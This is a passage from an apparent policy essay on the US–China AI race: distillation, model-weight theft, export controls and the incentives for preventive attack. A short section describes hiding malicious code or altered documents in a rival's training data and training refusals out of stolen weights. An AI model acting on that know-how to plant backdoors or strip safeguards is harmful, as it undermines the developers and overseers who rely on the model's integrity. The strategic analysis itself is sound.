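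If the follower then also stole the finished model, it could have the model running in two months instead of taking about ten to catch up. The leader would still have the model to itself during those two months, and could probably run many more copies than the follower afterwards. The theft would also have to succeed at the right time, because a model stolen in month 12 would be at 0.29, which is less than the follower would reach by month 18 without stealing anything.

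### What if access to the leader's models ended?

The lags recorded since 2025 show how well Chinese companies have done with access to American technology. Besides distillation, tilmanr and Schaeffer list other forms of this access, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from abroad and the use of American models in Chinese companies' own research. They think the most important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, because that is when China might overtake them.

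A Chinese government considering whether to wait needs to know how far it would fall behind if American companies kept developing AI and it could no longer learn from them.

In the extreme case, where all diffusion stops on the first day, the follower in Gan's model barely advances. Over 18 months, its lag grows from 6 months to 19. The leader's AI surpasses human scientists in every field before the follower's AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself.

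A real follower would do much better, because no government can stop all ideas from spreading and Chinese companies also make original improvements. A partial loss of access is more realistic. If the follower learns from the leader at half the usual rate, it needs 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing.

祁 thinks China may face both problems at once. American companies are trying to prevent distillation, so less of their progress reaches competitors, while their own models are becoming more useful in their research. In the past, when American models improved, Chinese companies could also distill them to train better models. 祁 adds that there isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that a lasting difference in research speed has formed.

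Chinese companies could train a model without any outputs from American models to get a rough idea of how they would do without access to them, but they would have to use scarce chips on a model that would probably be worse. If their engineers still used American coding agents to build it, the test would not capture all of their dependence.

### What acceleration does to the decision to attack

Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, acceleration makes the leader so strong that the follower loses its whole share, but the follower catches up after ten months. It then loses about 0.3, roughly as much as it would lose by attacking. That loss barely justifies an attack if the leader concedes nothing, and it is far below the threshold of 0.9 if the leader concedes everything at the start.

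So even a very large gap isn't a good reason to attack if it is temporary. The follower's main worry must be that the leader will use those ten months to make its advantage permanent. A chance of less than one in five that this happens would be enough to restore the motive for attack, even with full concessions. A gap of 0.64 surely makes a permanent advantage more likely than a gap of 0.06 does, though neither Gan's model nor Anthropic's data shows by how much.

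Acceleration also leaves the follower less time to decide. In the race above, the gap is only 0.19 after a year but reaches 0.64 six months later. A government that waits for unmistakable evidence might have only a few months to negotiate, and the leader can offer less in a few months than in a year. Acting earlier means relying on weak evidence, perhaps something like the METR assessment, which has a central estimate of a doubling but allows for an acceleration of only 1.3 times.

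The same speed makes a small attack less useful. The follower's catch-up time stays at about ten months or more throughout the race, so a few months of sabotage would delay the leader without removing its lead. To catch up, the follower would have to stop the leader for most of a year, which would probably take a much larger and more visible campaign. Stealing the leader's model would bring the follower closer in about two months, if it could still get into the leader's systems.

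## What happens to the risk of attack when the leader defends its lead?

A follower that relies on the leader's models can lose access to them. During 2026 the American government and American AI companies tried harder to cut off Chinese developers. If they succeed, China will take longer to catch up and have more reason to attack. But the leader can also start a war, and it has less reason to if it can protect its advantage peacefully.

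### What the United States has done

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information about attackers with AI companies, helping them coordinate, working with them to develop good defences and exploring ways to hold the culprits accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties, although PBS headlined its report *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

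A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Despite its name, the bill is mainly about distillation. It would give the government 180 days to identify who had extracted abilities from American models and who had sold them fraudulent accounts, and would create a public list of the attackers. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could hold back sanctions if the companies stopped. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

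In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made stronger accusations. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. The advisory also lists the American models that each company targeted, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). A month later, members of both parties proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, should help companies counter distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

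| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises companies information and help, and considers penalties | Issued in April, with no penalties of its own |
| Model Theft Act | Would list attackers and allow sanctions | Passed a House committee in April, not law by mid-November |
| Joint security advisory | Names six companies and recommends defences | Published in September, not binding |
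| NIST bill | Would produce federal guidance on distillation | Proposed in October |
| Chip controls | Limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them | Already in force, and Congress was preparing tighter rules in July |
| Hidden reasoning | Keeps a model's step-by-step working from customers | Common among American developers, but some users get around it |
| Limited release | Keeps the newest models from most outsiders | Each company decides for each model |

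AI companies are also closing accounts involved in distillation. In July, Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said the company was shutting down "on the order of millions" of these accounts per week (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

But the resellers that supply Chinese customers expect to have accounts banned. CNAS found that the most popular reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales, and that another company listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Cloud services also make distillation harder to detect. Amazon, for example, promises its customers that it won't share their prompts or the models' answers with the models' developers, so Anthropic might never see a distillation campaign that reached Claude through Amazon.

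Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List might not stop it from using American models either, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answering questions over the internet as covered by the export rules. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, freeze the resellers' assets and ban Americans from serving the Chinese developers involved. If the developers carried on, the government would freeze their assets too. IAPS also wants specific penalties, along with new rules on chips.

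### How a longer lead could make an attack more likely

Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, which would mean distillation had roughly halved it. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate of distillation's effect, and Lambert believes distillation matters much less. A White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*), but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for that.

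If Chhabra is right, ending distillation could change the follower's decision in the earlier worked example. Suppose the follower loses its whole share of the stakes while it is behind. With a nine-month lag it loses about 0.27, slightly less than the 0.3 it would lose by attacking. With an 18-month lag it loses about 0.52, so it does better by attacking unless the leader compensates it with at least 0.22.

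A longer lead also gives the leader more time to make its advantage permanent. If the chance of this is 1 percent each month (an invented figure), the follower's expected loss is about 0.56 with a nine-month lag and 1.03 with an 18-month lag. The second figure exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so an attack would be worthwhile even if the leader conceded everything this year.

Defending the lead is much less dangerous when the lead isn't decisive, but such a lead is also less valuable. A follower that loses only half its share, with no risk of a permanent loss, gives up about 0.26 over 18 months and still has no reason to attack.

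Trying to cut off the follower could do harm even if it fails, because the follower may take it as a sign of hostility. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes NSTM-4 as part of a new round of technology controls and as a sign of American unease about China's AI progress, especially its open models. If the Chinese government agrees, it may expect the United States to use any future advantage against it. Ineffective restrictions would then make the follower more afraid of falling behind without changing the lag.

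Restrictions probably can't hold a follower back forever. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND economic model in which the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads. Controls that raise the cost therefore weaken over time even if the rules stay the same. This gives a follower somewhat less reason to attack, because it can still expect to catch up eventually, but the effect is weaker if the leader needs only a few extra months to gain a permanent advantage.

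### Should the leader leave its models open to theft?

The leader could reduce the follower's fear by leaving its own security weaker than it could be. Delaney lists this as an option for people who would rather have China and the United States hold each other back through the threat of sabotage than have the United States race ahead. The leader would forgo level 5 security, which should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Rivals could then see what was happening inside American AI projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks rather than missiles. Delaney doesn't endorse the idea. American companies appear to be well below level 5 already, so it would mean dropping a plan to reach that level rather than lowering existing defences.

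CNAS takes the opposite view. It warns that Chinese developers are keeping what they gain from each generation of American models at a time when AI may begin to speed up its own development. That would make this a bad time to let a follower stay close. But if the lead is about to become much more valuable, a follower also has more to fear from losing access.

Hendrycks and colleagues are worried about different thieves: terrorists and other rogue actors who could use AI to help with hacking or engineering viruses. Delaney's option is partly compatible with keeping models away from them. Level 4 security should stop terrorists and even routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, but not a top-priority operation on which a government might spend up to $1 billion. However, a government that steals a model may guard it badly or publish it, and rogue actors could then get it.

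Tolerating theft also directly strengthens a rival's armed forces. According to CNAS, a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's AI. Kratsios, quoted by ASIS International, warned that distillers can deliberately remove the original model's security measures. The United States would be accepting this to avoid an attack that may be unlikely anyway, so it seems reasonable not to tolerate theft unless the risk of attack is high.

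Hansen makes a different argument for protecting the lead, that it gives the United States time to develop its models safely. A developer with an extra six months could delay a dangerous model for that long without falling behind. But the extra time helps only if the leader uses it for safety work. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence raises the risk of losing control of it, so a leader that uses the time to build stronger models might be no safer than before.

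Sytsma's model suggests a compromise in which the leader could use the delay that controls create to restrict the other things someone needs to turn AI into a weapon. Making a virus, for example, takes laboratory supplies as well as advice from an AI model, and governments might be able to control those supplies long after the AI models have spread. Such safeguards would do more against terrorists than against a state with its own laboratories, so they would reduce misuse without cutting off the follower.

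### When theft looks like sabotage

A spy who wants to copy a model and a saboteur who wants to ruin it may both begin by stealing passwords, studying the network and trying to stay hidden. If the leader finds an intruder at this stage, it may be unable to tell whether it has caught a spy or a saboteur.

Chinese hackers have already given American officials reason to fear both spying and sabotage. CNAS notes that one group, Salt Typhoon, broke into major American telecommunications companies, and another, Volt Typhoon, got into critical infrastructure ahead of any crisis. Access to telephone networks is useful for spying, while hidden access to infrastructure is more useful for causing damage once a crisis begins.

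Theft and sabotage look more different in their later stages. A thief has to move very large files out of the company, while a saboteur changes data or code. A company can check its finished weights against an offline copy, but it is much harder to check that nobody has altered a few documents among trillions of tokens of training data.

A theft might set the leader back even if the thief changes nothing. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its own models with sensitive work. An intruder who only copied a model would raise the same suspicion, and the leader could lose months if it decided to retrain the model.

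This risk makes theft less attractive as a substitute for attack. In the earlier example, stealing the weights was better than attacking if the follower's losses from the theft were less than 0.12 years of the stakes. A 10 percent chance that the leader mistakes the theft for sabotage and retaliates, doing damage worth 1.2 years of the stakes, would be an expected loss of 0.12 years, which reaches that limit by itself.

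Distillation is much less likely than a break-in to be mistaken for an attack, since a customer who sends questions to a model can't reach its weights or training data. This gives the leader a reason to secure its weights before it stops distillation, so that the follower still has the less dangerous way to catch up. If the leader stops distillation while its weights are poorly protected, it may push the follower towards break-ins.

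### Reassuring the follower without giving it the model

The leader could instead keep its models and try to convince the follower that it won't abuse them. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. They doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be.

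One weakness of the proposal about models' behaviour is that developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The follower would have to believe that the United States hadn't done this to its own models and wasn't hiding others. When American companies keep their methods secret to slow down competitors, they also make such assurances harder to check.

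More speculatively, the United States could hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest putting many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state.

An aggressive leader is deterred only if it would lose at least as much as it expects to gain. In the earlier example, taking the follower's entire share forever is worth 3.6 years of the stakes, so the chips the leader deposits would have to be worth at least that much to it. If the follower were certain to catch up after two years, the leader would gain only about 0.68 years of the stakes, and a much smaller deposit would be enough. A deposit of the right size might still fail to deter the leader if AI made it so rich that it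 no longer cared about the chips, or so powerful that it could take them back by force.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that would work only in defence and systems that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment, because United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a military version would need a trustworthy way to detect who had attacked whom, and each side would have a reason to deceive it. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

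Even a leader with good intentions may change its mind later. If there is a probability q that it will, the follower loses V when that happens, and attacking now costs c, then Patell and Guest find that the follower will hold back as long as

q ≤ c / V

The table applies this to the earlier example. An attack costs 0.3, and an abusive leader takes the follower's entire share until the follower catches up.

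| How long the leader could abuse its advantage | Follower's loss, V | Highest risk of abuse it would accept, q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.68 | 44% |
| 5 years | 1.47 | 20% |
| 10 years | 2.34 | 13% |
| Permanently | 3.60 | 8% |

A follower that expects to catch up in two years can therefore accept an almost 50 percent chance that the leader will turn on it. If it expects never to catch up, it needs to be at least 92 percent sure that the leader won't. Measures that slow the follower increase its need for reassurance and make that reassurance harder to provide.

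The leader can also make attacks less effective without slowing the follower down. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 430*, RAND advises building dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience central in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for the dangers of the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

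Protecting data centres seems less provocative than cutting off a rival's access, but it has risks too. If quiet sabotage stops working, a frightened follower has only more violent options left. New sites also take years to build, and the follower might strike before they are ready.

### Why the leader might attack the follower

A leader also stands to lose when its rival catches up, as the American debate about preventive war after 1945 showed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models this problem with a new military technology that shifts power towards the states that have it. When one state already has the technology, war is more likely if the other is likely to obtain it, and if its spread would cause a large and lasting shift in power. When neither state has it, war is more likely if one has a much better chance of getting it.

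Their 2016 article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, adds uncertainty about the other side's progress. One state tries to build a bomb while its opponent sees only imperfect signs of how far it has got. War is costly and the project may fail, so the opponent has a reason to wait until it believes the bomb is close. It can err by attacking a project that has stalled or by waiting until the bomb is finished.

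By this reasoning, a single stolen AI model would rarely justify a war, because newer models soon overtake it. A follower that could keep up permanently would cause a more lasting shift. The leader would also have less time to decide than in the nuclear case. A bomb project takes years to produce its first weapon, but Chinese AI developers are already only months behind, so the leader might not see a clear moment when the follower was about to succeed.

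The earlier condition for attack also applies to the leader, with the roles reversed. Suppose the leader now gets 80 percent of the stakes and will get only 60 percent once the follower catches up. If an attack preserves the lead forever, it saves the leader 0.2 a year, or 1.8 in total. To prevent the attack, the follower can offer at most the 0.2 it still has this year. If the leader would lose 0.3 by fighting, its threshold for attacking is 0.5. The follower's threshold was higher, at 0.9, because the leader could offer more than a weak follower can.

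An attack that only delays the follower is less attractive. It would have to cause a delay of about three years to be worthwhile, or 1.7 years if the follower offered nothing. If the expected harm to the leader from retaliation exceeds 1.6 years of the stakes, the follower can prevent even an attack that would preserve the lead forever. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the United States bombed its nuclear program in 2025.

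### Which kind of attack is more likely?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

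Their framework has four factors: the expected power shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The table roughly applies these factors to the United States and China.

| Factor | China attacks to prevent an American monopoly | The United States attacks to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Could be enormous, but China would have to act before AGI had proved its value | Loss of an advantage that the United States already has, though probably not of its independence |
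| How well an attack would work | Has to stop a richer country with more chips | Could use the leader's own AI, but China may already have the methods |
| Cost | Retaliation by a stronger nuclear power | Retaliation by a weaker nuclear power |
| Expected conflict | China may fear American coercion | The United States may fear a hostile rival with equal AI |

The follower has the stronger motive if it expects to lose everything. In the earlier example, a follower that expected to permanently lose its entire share would accept an expected harm of up to 3 years of the stakes, compared with 1.6 for the leader. So the size of the loss alone doesn't explain RAND's conclusion.

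Timing probably explains more of it. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act while AGI is still a prediction that many politicians don't believe, whereas a state with a monopoly has seen what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an American exercise that supports the idea that belief matters. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted the government to respond more aggressively and bypass normal procedures.

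Clark concludes from the RAND study that governments need to understand how powerful AI could become, but that leaders who expect it to bring a decisive and lasting advantage are more likely to consider an attack.

### Could a monopoly be worth a war if AI spreads quickly?

If the follower can copy the leader's AI within a few months, an attack may not preserve the monopoly long enough to justify a war. According to Clark's summary of the RAND study, the risk of preventive attack falls when countries expect to have time to catch up. Fast copying should similarly reduce the leader's incentive to attack. A strike on Chinese data centres wouldn't erase methods that researchers had already learned, and China could keep copies of a stolen model in many places. If the attack delayed China by only one year, the leader in the example would gain 0.18 from the delay and lose 0.3 from the war.

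That reasoning works for models and methods but less well for the chips a follower needs to use them. Those chips sit in large buildings, and replacing them could take years if an attack also damaged the factories that make them. As AI models become easier to copy, the leader's advantage depends more on chips, and the follower's chips become a more tempting target.

A short monopoly could also be worth fighting for if the leader could use it to gain permanent control. In the example, taking the follower's remaining 0.4 forever would be worth 3.6 to the leader. A quick attack that raised the chance of this by 10 percentage points would have an expected gain of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.3 the leader would lose by attacking. Fast copying would not remove this motive, and might encourage the leader to act before it lost the chance. But the threat of nuclear retaliation could easily make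 the loss much higher than 0.3, and a leader would need great confidence in its AI to risk a war for a few extra months.

Theft could frighten the leader more than gradual copying does. When the follower catches up through published methods and distillation, the leader can watch the gap narrow and adjust its demands. A stolen model could close a large gap within two months, and sudden power shifts of this kind are the hardest to manage through bargaining. If the leader knew that its weights were vulnerable, it might consider a preemptive attack on the computers the follower would use to run them. Better security would remove that reason to attack the follower, but it would give the follower more reason to attack the leader.

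For now, American officials have peaceful ways to protect the lead, including chip controls, account bans and better security, and these cost far less than a war. The danger may be greater if officials stop distillation but China stays only a few months behind. Those who had thought distillation was the main reason for China's progress would then have to accept a close rival or consider harsher measures.
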